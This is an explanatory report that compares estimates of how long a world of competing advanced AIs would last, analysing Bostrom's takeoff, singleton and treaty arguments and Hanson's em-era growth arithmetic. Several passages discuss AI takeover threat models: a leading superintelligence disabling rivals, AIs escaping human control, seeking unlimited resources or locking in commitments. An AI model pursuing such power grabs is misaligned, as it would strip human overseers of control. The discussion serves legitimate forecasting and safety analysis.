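# How long would a world of rival advanced AIs last? The published estimates compared

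## What exactly is being estimated, and when does the clock start and stop?

In writing about the future of AI, a multipolar world is one in which several AI systems, or several states or firms equipped with AI, hold power and none can dictate to the rest. Many researchers expect advanced AI to arrive in such a world, because companies and governments in more than one country are working on it. They disagree about whether one rival would then overpower the others, the rivals would merge or bind themselves by treaty, or they would go on competing for a very long time. A few writers have estimated how long the competition would last, and a few more have published stories with enough dates for a reader to work it out.

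The figures are hard to compare because the writers seldom start and stop the clock at the same events. Two people who agree on everything that will happen can still give durations that differ by a factor of three.

### Poles and singletons

The word "multipolar" comes from international relations, where scholars call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether one, two or more than two great powers dominate it. AI writers use the word more loosely. The AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a glossary entry on a site for AI safety researchers, covers any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. That includes a contest between an American and a Chinese AI program, which a political scientist would call bipolar.

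An estimate of how long a multipolar world lasts means little unless it specifies what counts as a pole. If a government nationalizes its five leading AI firms while a foreign rival stays in the race, the contest between that country's firms is over, but the contest between states continues. The glossary definition also doesn't specify when the multipolar period begins. It specifies only what would end the period, and since nobody has yet taken over the world, the definition fits every year of history so far.

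The opposite condition is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and who gets which territory. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

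Very different arrangements fit the definition. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to thwart. He also allowed for singletons without a ruler. If all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, or if a moral code spread because its followers favored one another, the values and the people who held them could together count as the single agency. A singleton can contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might do so little beyond keeping the peace that people hardly noticed it. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes the requirement more simply, as humanity behaving roughly like one coherent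 agent.

This breadth makes treaties hard to classify. Suppose the United States and China, each with its own superintelligent AI, sign an agreement that divides up the world's resources and appoints inspectors to enforce the division. The world looks multipolar, because each state keeps its government and its AI. But if the inspectors can stop either state from breaking the agreement, the arrangement has both of the powers Bostrom listed, so it is a singleton with two members.

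*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is easy to classify as a proposal for a multipolar world. It recommends what it calls a Multipolar Strategy, adapted from Cold War deterrence, nonproliferation and containment, and deterrence requires separate powers that can still hurt each other. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, an essay on whether an early or late arrival of advanced AI is better for the future, is harder to classify. It says the danger of great-power war might pass if one country gains a decisive advantage, or if several countries use AI-enabled coordination technology to broker a stable division of power. Readers will disagree about whether such a bargain ends the multipolar world or makes it permanent. Bostrom's definition suggests that there is no singleton yet if a member could still leave the agreement and defend itself.

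### Advantage and takeoff

If one power ends the rivalry, it is usually assumed to do so by gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* describes this as enough superiority for complete world domination. It notes that the advantage depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that now.

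Whether a lead in AI ends the multipolar world also depends on how far behind the rivals are. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over competitors with today's systems, but not over a competitor whose AI is only slightly worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that superintelligent AI yields a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermines that power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. A state could therefore lead in AI for years while the world stayed multipolar.

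Even a real advantage may go unused. In the online discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), commenters argued about the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and building more before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived this too. The United States never tried, and its monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in 1949. Whichever commenter was right, the world did not become a singleton in 1945, so the date when someone acquires the means to dominate is at best an early estimate of when the rivalry ends.

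Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen definitions, which differ in what they measure. Bostrom used clock time, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Tobias Baumann preferred to track autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity, and allowed for "economic time" or "political time", which adjust for how fast the economy or society is changing. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence, edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, suggests measuring how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human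 pace, happen in each calendar year.

Durations in this report are in calendar time unless otherwise stated. A mind that runs much faster than a human mind would live through far more in the same interval.

Takeoff is easy to confuse with the multipolar period, but either can end first. If one laboratory's AI goes from human-level to vastly superhuman in a weekend, the rivalry may end before takeoff does. If all the rivals advance together, takeoff can end with all of them still competing and decades of competition ahead. A multipolar period can also begin early. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17*, a later post in Grace's reading group, observed that many AI-equipped powers could be competing well before anyone can build a superintelligence.

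### Where to start counting

A forecaster might start the clock at the first human-level AI, at the point where AI does most of the work in the economy, or at the first superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways.

Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is probably the worst starting point for the clock, because people cannot agree whether it has happened. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said AGI was here. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had given a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, also from September 2026, reports two other views. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with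 language models, and announced its arrival in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig. Joscha Bach, who was in the field long before the current boom, thinks today's systems still fall short because they need enormous amounts of text and computing power to learn what they know.

The policy researcher Helen Toner attributes the spread to AI's uneven abilities. AI systems are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, so they may meet one of the rival definitions many years before the next. If AI had moved smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it would have met all of them at about the same time.

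Planned Obsolescence notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a mild version of it in mind, which makes the gap between AGI and radical superintelligence look longer than it would to someone with a stricter standard. A milder definition also adds years to a multipolar period measured from AGI, because the period starts sooner, even when forecasters agree about the events themselves.

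Starting the clock when AI does most of the work avoids some of this, since economists can try to measure who does what. But that date depends on adoption as well as ability, and a country could have capable AI for years before its firms and ministries rely on it. Another post in Planned Obsolescence proposes a stricter milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that control enough chips, power plants and robots to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. Cotra still expects a period when a few people do odd jobs in the system and nobody can tell whether it needs them.

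If the clock instead starts at the first superintelligence and that system promptly defeats everyone else, the measured multipolar period is roughly zero, even if a dozen powers with human-level AI had been competing for the previous decade.

### Where to stop

The rivalry itself can end in two ways. One power may win, by force or by outgrowing the rest until they no longer matter. Or the rivals may merge, through a binding treaty or because their AIs come to have the same goals.

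Writers also end their accounts at events that don't stop the rivalry. One is humans losing their influence while several AI systems go on competing. This is the ending that matters to most readers, but it is hard to date because influence declines gradually, and people may keep their titles and votes long after they stop making the decisions. Another is human extinction, which is a definite event, but the remaining AIs could still be rivals afterwards. Planned Obsolescence distinguishes between the two. It says that an AI takeover need not kill everyone, and that it is unclear exactly what should count as a takeover.

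An era can also end because a new kind of economy begins. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* attributes to the economist Robin Hanson the view that history is a series of growth modes, each faster than the last. Someone who divides history this way may stop the clock when the next mode starts, regardless of who holds power.

### One timeline, four answers

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose human-level AI first appears in 2030 and several competing blocs have it. By 2031 AI runs most of the economy. From 2033 humans have no real influence, though the blocs and their AIs keep competing. In 2040 one bloc becomes supreme and the rest submit.

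| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI (2030) | One bloc supreme (2040) | 10 | The whole rivalry between powers with advanced AI |
| AI runs most of the economy (2031) | One bloc supreme (2040) | 9 | Rivalry in an economy that AI runs |
| Humans lose influence (2033) | One bloc supreme (2040) | 7 | Rivalry among AIs, with people as bystanders |
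| Human-level AI (2030) | Humans lose influence (2033) | 3 | The part of the rivalry in which people still have a say |

Four forecasters who all accepted this story could publish these four numbers and appear to disagree widely. Counting from 2031 to 2033 would add a fifth answer, two years. Someone who sided with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig and dated AGI to 2023 would get 17 years from the same ending. If the supreme bloc of 2040 were a treaty among the old rivals, a reader who regards treaty-bound states as multipolar would say that the period had not ended.

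### Stated, implied and open-ended estimates

Some authors give a duration outright, which is a stated estimate. It still needs a start and an end, and sometimes the author supplies only one.

An implied estimate comes from subtracting one date in a story from another. The reader chooses which two events to use, and the invented timeline shows how much the result can vary with that choice. The dates may also be weak evidence of what the author expects. A scenario is usually one of many paths its author thinks possible, and the author may have picked a specific date, such as March 2034 for a victory, only because the story needed one.

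An open-ended account describes a world of rivals but gives no end point. The author may believe the arrangement would last indefinitely, or may have been writing about something else. Recording the duration as "forever", or as a number, would mean making up an estimate for the author.

A scenario that ends with the rivals still standing gives only a minimum duration. Suppose one opens in 2030 with three AI-equipped blocs and breaks off in 2035 with all three intact. This implies only that the author expected the blocs to last at least five years on that path. Medical statisticians treat a patient who is still alive when a five-year trial closes in the same way. They call the observation censored and record survival of five years or more, because treating the closing date as a date of death would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Entering the scenario as "five years" would likewise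 make multipolar worlds look shorter-lived. If the story had one bloc defeat the others in its final chapter, the date of that defeat would be a real implied end.

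## Why did Bostrom expect a multipolar outcome to be short-lived?

Bostrom discussed multipolar outcomes in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of AI. He warned at the start of the chapter that a society of competing superintelligent powers is "not necessarily attractive, nor long-lasting". He gave no number of years, and he said only that the competition might not last, rather than predicting that it wouldn't.

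In chapters 4 and 5 of the book, Bostrom argued that one project might get so far ahead during takeoff that no multipolar world would follow. In chapter 11, he supposed that several powers came out of takeoff roughly equal, and described how a further technological leap, a change in the size organizations can reach, or a treaty could still lead to a single power.

### How fast takeoff would be

Bostrom's takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult in general intelligence. It ends at what he called strong superintelligence, far beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. He admitted that a slow takeoff might sound the most plausible, since the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions were slow too. He still thought it improbable, and he summarized his reasons in a formula:

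Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low around human level. A machine that could read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed would master the Library of Congress within weeks, and its owners could make it more powerful by buying more computers. He expected optimization power to rise as early success attracted money and researchers. It would rise much faster after the crossover, his name for the point where the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

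Bostrom illustrated the speeds he had in mind with a worked example. It assumes that outside effort is a constant, *c*, and that recalcitrance falls as the system's capability, *I*, rises, so that it equals 1/*I*. Before the crossover, capability grows at the rate *cI*, and Bostrom chose *c* so that capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computer hardware and software combined. He set the system's own effort equal to *I*, so it matches *c* at the crossover, and capability then grows at the rate (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover, and the equation gives infinity at 18 months, though physical limits would intervene before that.

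Bostrom offered this only as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work of improving itself, the same formula gives exponential growth, which does not reach infinity in a finite time. He conceded that nobody knew how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level AI, and that he could not exclude a slow takeoff.

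### How far ahead the leader would be

Whether takeoff leaves one power or several depends on how long it lasts compared with the leader's head start. Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union to estimate that head start.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
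| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that rivals in strategically important projects typically lag the leader by a few months to a few years. The figures depend on what counts as catching up. The 36-month gap for the hydrogen bomb is correct only if the Soviets caught up in 1955, when they first tested a bomb that got most of its power from fusion. Their 1953 bomb also involved some fusion.

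The time rivals need to catch up with a leader has shrunk over the centuries. China kept a monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, which no modern state could hope to match. But Bostrom doubted that the lag would shrink to nothing, because one project will usually have better staff or happen on a better idea. Even a rival that can see everything the leader does may need many months to switch to the better approach.

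The second country caught up in all six races, so the table measures how long a lead lasts when the follower is free to keep working. In none of the races did the leader use its head start to stop the follower, which is what would end a multipolar world.

Bostrom compared these lags with the possible lengths of takeoff. If takeoff lasts days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader will finish before the runner-up starts, so he thought it highly unlikely that two projects would be in a fast takeoff at once. He thought it highly likely that several would be in a slow takeoff at once. In a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, there could easily be either one project or several.

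Two projects may be in takeoff at the same time and still finish months apart. Bostrom imagined a one-year takeoff, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and a rival that starts six months after the leader. When the leader finishes at month 12, the rival is still three months from the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and a chance to disable its competitors permanently.

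In her reading group on the book, Grace pointed out that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that others are improving about as fast as the project itself. If so, the two projects would look evenly matched for most of the year, and the gap would open only near the end.

Bostrom accepted that followers could narrow the gap more easily by copying the leader's ideas, like cyclists sheltering behind the rider in front, but he noted that a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter. He also thought an AI would keep secrets better than a company does, since it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe. But he acknowledged in an endnote that an AI is software, so a thief could carry it off on a memory device.

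In the discussion of this chapter that Grace hosted, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that very fast progress could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's.

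### Why a leader might hold back

A project with a decisive advantage would also have to use it to form a singleton. Bostrom, too, used the American nuclear monopoly as his test case. He thought the monopoly may have given the United States a decisive military advantage, or the chance to get one, and he described two ways the country could have formed a singleton.

One way to use the nuclear monopoly was to threaten a first strike against any country that tried to build a bomb, and to carry out the threat if necessary. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both argued for something like this. The gentler way was to trade the monopoly for a strong world authority, and the United States tried a version of this in 1946. The Baruch Plan would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their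 vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that the other members would outvote the Soviet Union.

Bostrom used this and other cases to identify several reasons why people hold back. They seldom gamble everything, even at fair odds. A state won't risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion, for example. Many people follow moral rules or act out a role instead of trying to maximize anything. They can't be sure what would follow a grab for power, and they have to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the other twenty-five, so each of the hundred has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. Nuclear conquest would also have done appalling harm.

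Bostrom argued that these restraints would be weaker for a superintelligent AI. It might want resources without limit and foresee the results of its actions more clearly. If it were a single agent, it would have no factions to worry about. Great technological superiority would also make winning easier and less destructive. He imagined a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without injuring anyone, or win over their populations with a very effective advertising campaign for global unity.

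Most of this assumes that the AI itself makes the decision. If a government or a company's board still controls it, the old caution and fear of factions apply again. Bostrom made the point about factions in an endnote, adding that by then even human groups might have found reliable ways to bind themselves to an agreement. So the case for a quick end to the rivalry is stronger if humans have already lost control of the leading AI.

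### A second transition

In chapter 11, Bostrom supposes that no project won during takeoff and several superintelligent powers coexist. He suggests that a second technological leap could then produce a single winner. In his main example, the first superintelligences are brain emulations, software copies of human minds, competing in an economy like the one Robin Hanson described. The emulations do research, and eventually one group builds an AI that can improve itself.

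The mechanism depends on how fast research runs after takeoff. Suppose two powers came through takeoff a few days apart, a gap too small to matter at the time. Research afterwards runs thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than when humans did it. At a thousand times the human pace, a three-day lead is worth about eight years of human research, longer than any gap in Bostrom's table. He thought the leading power might complete the decisive technology in days, hours or minutes, before its rival could respond.

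Bostrom added that a power might be more willing to use its advantage this time. It would have superintelligent advice about its options and less reason to fear retaliation. An enemy that destroyed nine-tenths of a digital population would achieve little if the victims could be restored from backups.

Bostrom conceded that spying and copying might speed up as much as research does, in which case a lead would be no more of an advantage than before. The advantage depends on how sudden the breakthrough is compared with the general pace of events, and the faster everything else is moving, the less any one breakthrough will stand out. The speed of the post-takeoff world therefore supports his argument less than it first appears to.

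His estimate of "days, hours or minutes" also covers only the development of the decisive technology. He didn't estimate how long the rivals would coexist before anyone began work on it, and that wait would make up nearly all of the multipolar period. One commenter on *Superintelligence 17* thought an emulation economy might not stay multipolar for long, because AI research would continue. But another suggested that population growth and constant redistribution might leave everyone too poor to invest in difficult AI research, which would delay the second transition.

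Bostrom's example is dated, since AI has so far advanced without brain emulations. His general argument still applies because he allowed for any large enough breakthrough, including one in nanotechnology or in a military technology nobody has yet imagined.

### Superorganisms

Large organizations lose much of their effort to supervision, office politics and employees who pursue their own interests. These losses help limit how big a firm or a state can usefully become. Bostrom, drawing on the researcher Carl Shulman, suggested that digital minds could prevent many of them.

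Shulman proposed that competition among emulations would favor superorganisms, groups of copies that care about the group and not about their own survival. If the law forbade deleting emulations against their will, an employer of ordinary ones might have to pay for the upkeep of obsolete workers indefinitely. Members of a superorganism would delete themselves when nobody needed them. The group could create many variants of a worker, keep the most productive and delete the rest, and it would need few managers to supervise its members.

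A group copied from one person has a narrower range of talents than a firm that can hire anybody. Bostrom thought training would make up for some of this, since one copy could learn accounting while another learned electrical engineering. He also noted that the members needn't be copies, because any method of giving many AIs the same goal would have the same effect.

Shulman described a state that copies a loyal, carefully tested emulation billions of times to staff its army, police and civil service. A fresh copy would replace each one after a short time, before its opinions could drift. Such a state could assign one officer to every resident, and it might use these officers to defend a liberal constitution or to run a permanent tyranny.

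This is the chapter's weakest argument that the whole world would unify. Bostrom acknowledged that he could not rule out new technology breaking large units into smaller ones, but argued that greater uncertainty is itself a reason to give a singleton more credence than one otherwise would. That is fair but adds little support. If every rival can build superorganisms, each becomes larger and more loyal internally, and harder to conquer because its soldiers and officials cannot be bribed or divided. The mechanism could easily produce a few huge, durable blocs. Bostrom gave no timescale for it.

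### Unification by treaty

Superintelligent rivals would have much to gain from an agreement. They could avoid wars and arms races, settle space at a sensible pace, and test new kinds of AI thoroughly before anyone used them. An agent with limited wants would also prefer a guaranteed share of the future to a fight that might leave it with nothing.

Human states already forgo many agreements that would benefit all of them, and Bostrom examined which of the obstacles would remain in a world of advanced AIs. One obstacle is the difficulty of checking that everyone complies. New inspection technology would help, but much of the activity would take place inside computers, where cheats might hide it with encryption. Reliable lie detectors could verify compliance if leaders agreed to regular tests. But a leader could still pass by ordering subordinates to cheat and then erasing his or her own memory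 of the order.

If a party could gain so much by cheating that punishment no longer mattered, detection would not be enough, and the parties would need an enforcer stronger than any of them. Bostrom recognized that this enforcer would itself be a singleton, so his treaty route ends in the arrangement of treaty-bound states that is hard to classify as one pole or many. He thought superintelligent parties would be much more likely than humans to design an enforcer they could all trust.

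The AIs would still have to agree on how to divide the gains. If two people can make a dollar by cooperating and each insists on sixty cents, they make nothing. AIs might be able to bind themselves irrevocably and prove that they had done so. The first to do this could commit to rejecting any deal that gave it less than 99% of the gains, and the others would have to accept 1% or get nothing. The others might protect themselves by committing even earlier to refuse unfair offers. If two AIs had each made an uncompromising commitment, they could fail to agree or end up in total war.

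Bostrom made his clearest statement about time at the end of the discussion. Even if the era began with several powers, he wrote, it might be that "a singleton would arise almost immediately" through a negotiated treaty. He saw no clear reason why hard bargaining would delay an agreement for long if the parties were ever going to reach one.

If the parties never agreed, Bostrom thought some kind of fighting might follow. One side might win and form a singleton, or the conflict might be "interminable", in which case a singleton might never form. The passage therefore allows for a multipolar period that ends almost immediately or one that never ends, and Bostrom didn't say how likely he thought either was. His confidence that bargaining would be quick is also somewhat at odds with his account of irrevocable commitments, which give the parties a new way to reach deadlock.

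### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom had leaned towards expecting unification since at least 2005, when he gave the name "singleton hypothesis" to the idea that a singleton will eventually form. His main evidence was the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation-states and then international organizations, which would lead to a single world order if it continued. He expected better surveillance and lie detection to promote unification and thought cryptography might hinder it. A catastrophe could speed it up, since the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war.

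The trend took many thousands of years to get this far, so it doesn't show whether the last step will take a decade or another millennium. It has not been steady either, since the breakup of the colonial empires after 1945 greatly increased the number of independent states.

Bostrom also suggested that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever, because it could use surveillance and other security technology to prevent internal challenges. This makes the hypothesis easier to believe but even less informative about timing. Suppose a multipolar world has a fixed chance each year of turning into a permanent singleton. If that chance is 10%, the rivalry is about as likely as not to end within seven years. At 1% the period is 69 years, and at 0.1% it is nearly 700. In each case a singleton eventually forms unless something else ends the rivalry first, so someone could accept the hypothesis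 and still expect the rivalry to last for centuries.

Other writers were less inclined to expect rivalry to be temporary. The introduction to *Superintelligence 17* said that the book's brief treatment of multipolar outcomes probably didn't reflect a broader consensus, and named Hanson as perhaps the most vocal of those who disagreed. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, divided the possible futures much as Bostrom had, but linked the many-AI future to a "stable-ish equilibrium".

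### Bostrom's writing since 2025

On his website in 2026, Bostrom called the birth of superintelligence "presumably not very far off". His recent papers are about how to govern and time its arrival. Like the book, they leave open how long a multipolar period would last.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposed that one or more corporations develop AGI under government rules, with shareholders from many countries. He described this as close to the status quo. The proposal works with one leading developer or with many, and a LessWrong page, *open global investment comparisons and critique*, calls the version with N companies OGI-N.

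In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) wrote that it was unclear which developer was ahead, and that any lead was a few months. That is near the short end of the gaps in his 2014 table. By his earlier reasoning, such a lead would still be ample if takeoff lasted days, but if it lasted several years, multiple developers could be in takeoff at once.

He also considered a front-runner that uses its lead to work on safety, pausing before it deploys its most advanced system. The pause would end when a competitor caught up, unless the competitor agreed to stop too. In many of his models the best pause lasts months or a few years, so a competitor might catch up before the leader had finished. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, neither could pause alone without falling behind, but Bostrom thought they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited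 period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centers were idle.

In these cases the leader lets its rivals catch up or bargains with them, whereas the leader in the 2014 example disables them. This is partly because the paper is about pauses, which require a developer willing to pause. Bostrom also thought competition would probably keep a pause from dragging on indefinitely, and he worried more about endless delay under a single dominant actor or a powerful international body.

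## How did Hanson reach an em era of a year or two?

Unlike Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson gave a number. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he described a world economy run by ems, his word for brain emulations, and thought its early phase might last a year or two. He got the number by treating history as a series of economic eras, so it is an estimate of how soon another kind of economy might replace the em economy. He didn't predict that any competitor would have won by then.

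### The em economy

Engineers would make an em by scanning a person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then running a computer model of them. The em would remember the person's past and could do the person's job. Hanson assumed that nobody would understand brains well enough to redesign them, so ems would think and feel much as humans do. But anyone with spare hardware could copy an em with all its memories and skills.

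An employer who finds an excellent engineer can hire ten thousand copies of her, so employers end up hiring copies of the same few people. Hanson called all the copies of one human a clan, and he expected most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. With so many able workers available on demand, nearly all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Peter McCluskey, reviewing *The Age of Em* on his blog Bayesian Investor in 2016, asked whether this meant wages 50% above subsistence or 1% above it, and thought Hanson hinted at 50%.

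Ems could run at speeds from a millionth to a million times human speed, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. Hanson expected about 1,000 times human speed to be typical. At that speed, ems would notice the delay in signals between computers, so two ems would have to be within about 15 kilometers of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. He therefore put most ems in a few huge, dense city-states. Humans would earn no wages and would live elsewhere, supported by their investments.

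Clans, firms and city-states compete in Hanson's em world, and he usually assumed light regulation. That world has far more rivals than a race between American and Chinese AI programs.

### Counting doublings

Hanson divided the human past into three eras of foraging, farming and industry. Within each, he argued, the economy grew roughly exponentially, so it doubled at regular intervals until a much faster way of growing replaced the old one. If the next era also ends after a limited number of doublings, its length is easy to calculate:

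Duration = number of doublings × doubling time

Long before the book, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. Most of the estimates came from population figures, which are a rough guide to output before industry because people lived near subsistence. The table compares his results, from a revision made in 2000, with the rounder doubling times in the book.

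| Era | Doubling time in the book | Doubling time in the paper | Doublings in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 |

The two doubling times for industry differ because of how the paper treats the change from one era to the next. Hanson combined an older and a newer way of growing, *x* and *y*, in a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

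Output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. The changeover is abrupt when *a* is large and very gradual when *a* is near zero. The best fit was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. On this reading, the Industrial Revolution was still under way in 2000, so the 15-year doubling time was a blend of slow farming-era growth and a faster industrial rate.

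Hanson estimated the next doubling time by assuming that growth would speed up by about as much as it had at earlier transitions. Starting from a doubling time of 6.3 years, this gave 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which earlier speedup he used. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". If the next era lasted between 7.6 and 9.2 doublings, it would take only 10 to 21 weeks.

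The book's rounder figures give a longer era. Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and industrial economies about 67 times as fast as farming ones. Dividing 15 years by these speedups gives a doubling time of between three weeks and just under three months. Hanson described, in the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters, an economy that doubles every few weeks or months and might double another ten times within a year or two. Ten doublings at those speeds would take between seven months and two and a quarter years, so "a year or two" is a fair summary.

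This explanation fits less well with some of Hanson's other statements. His summary of the second chapter gives a doubling time of less than a month and a total duration of a year or two. At that rate, ten doublings would take less than ten months, and even one year would include more than twelve. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he expected growth 60 to 250 times as fast as today's and a doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 gives three months, not one, so the article seems to use the faster industrial rate from his paper.

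Modest changes in either number make a large difference to the era's length. Ten doublings of two weeks each take 20 weeks, while twenty doublings of six weeks each take 2.3 years. The table shows the duration in years for these and other combinations.

| Doublings | 2 weeks each | 1 month each | 6 weeks each | 3 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
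| 16 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

Hanson gave a still wider range in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message he posted to a mailing list in June 1998, where he put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. At four years per doubling, an era of ten doublings would last 40 years. His slow case in the paper, twenty doublings of two years each, also lasts 40 years.

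Hanson expected the economy to take roughly five years to go from today's growth rate to the new one, and he counted the ten doublings that make up the year or two from the end of that period. If several powers had ems from the beginning of the change, they could have been competing for six or seven years by the time the era ended.

### How good is the pattern?

Three eras are a very small sample, and the third, industry, hasn't finished. Its count of 9.2 doublings is therefore only a minimum, and by 2000 it had already passed the counts for foraging and farming. If industry had lasted for only as many doublings as one of those eras, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996.

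Hanson also looked at a fourth case, the growth of animal brains before humans, which he put at 16 doublings. That count would delay the next transition to about 2072 and make an em era with monthly doublings last 16 months. But he acknowledged that brain size and economic output are not directly comparable.

Hanson tested his models by giving them only the data up to 1900. His simpler model, which adds four exponential curves together, implied that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The model he preferred, which gave the doubling times in weeks, implied only 22-fold growth because it put the full arrival of industry about 40 years too late. Its industrial doubling time was almost the same, 6.4 years instead of 6.3. He concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

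Growth since then has been slower than the preferred model implies. In that model, the industrial mode becomes the larger part of the economy in 2020, so growth should have been rising towards a rate that doubles the economy every 6.3 years. The world economy grows at about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

The evidence from prehistory is weaker still. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson welcomed archaeological findings that farming villages had deep roots, because he expected growth to have accelerated smoothly before farming. He also called the data on early eras pretty poor.

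The larger difficulty is that nobody knows why eras should last for similar numbers of doublings. Hanson suggested that each new way of growing becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. That would explain why faster growth has to wait, but it would still allow a wait of three doublings in one era and thirty in the next. In the 2008 article he said the counts might be similar "for some as yet unknown reason". In the book he calls the resulting predictions fantastic and says they rest on poorly understood regularities in a few data points.

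The doubling time has some support apart from history. In another blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson pointed out that factories can already produce their own value in equipment in a few weeks to a few months. The economy can't grow that fast today because more machines are of little use without more workers. If factories could make the workers too, output would be proportional to capital. Economists write this as *Y* = *AK*, where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, now including machine workers, and *A* is output per unit of capital. If a constant share *s* of output goes into new capital, the economy grows at the rate *sA* and doubles about every 0.7/*sA*, so at 70% a month it would double every month.

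This argument doesn't depend on how quickly ems think. Hanson said that running workers faster should not by itself raise growth much, and that the main gain comes from producing labor as quickly as any other equipment. But the argument only covers how fast the economy doubles, not how many times. An economy that doubles every month could do so five times or fifty times before something replaces it.

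### A year or two in em time

For an em running at 1,000 times human speed, one calendar year feels like a thousand years. Hanson wrote that the whole era might seem to typical ems to last several millennia. At that speed, a year or two feels like one or two millennia, so "several" requires a somewhat faster em or a longer era.

Typical ems would find their world more stable than people find theirs today. If the economy doubled every month, a typical em would experience 83 years between doublings, compared with 15 years for a human in Hanson's industrial era. An em at the slowest speed he considered, a millionth of human speed, would experience the entire em era as about a minute.

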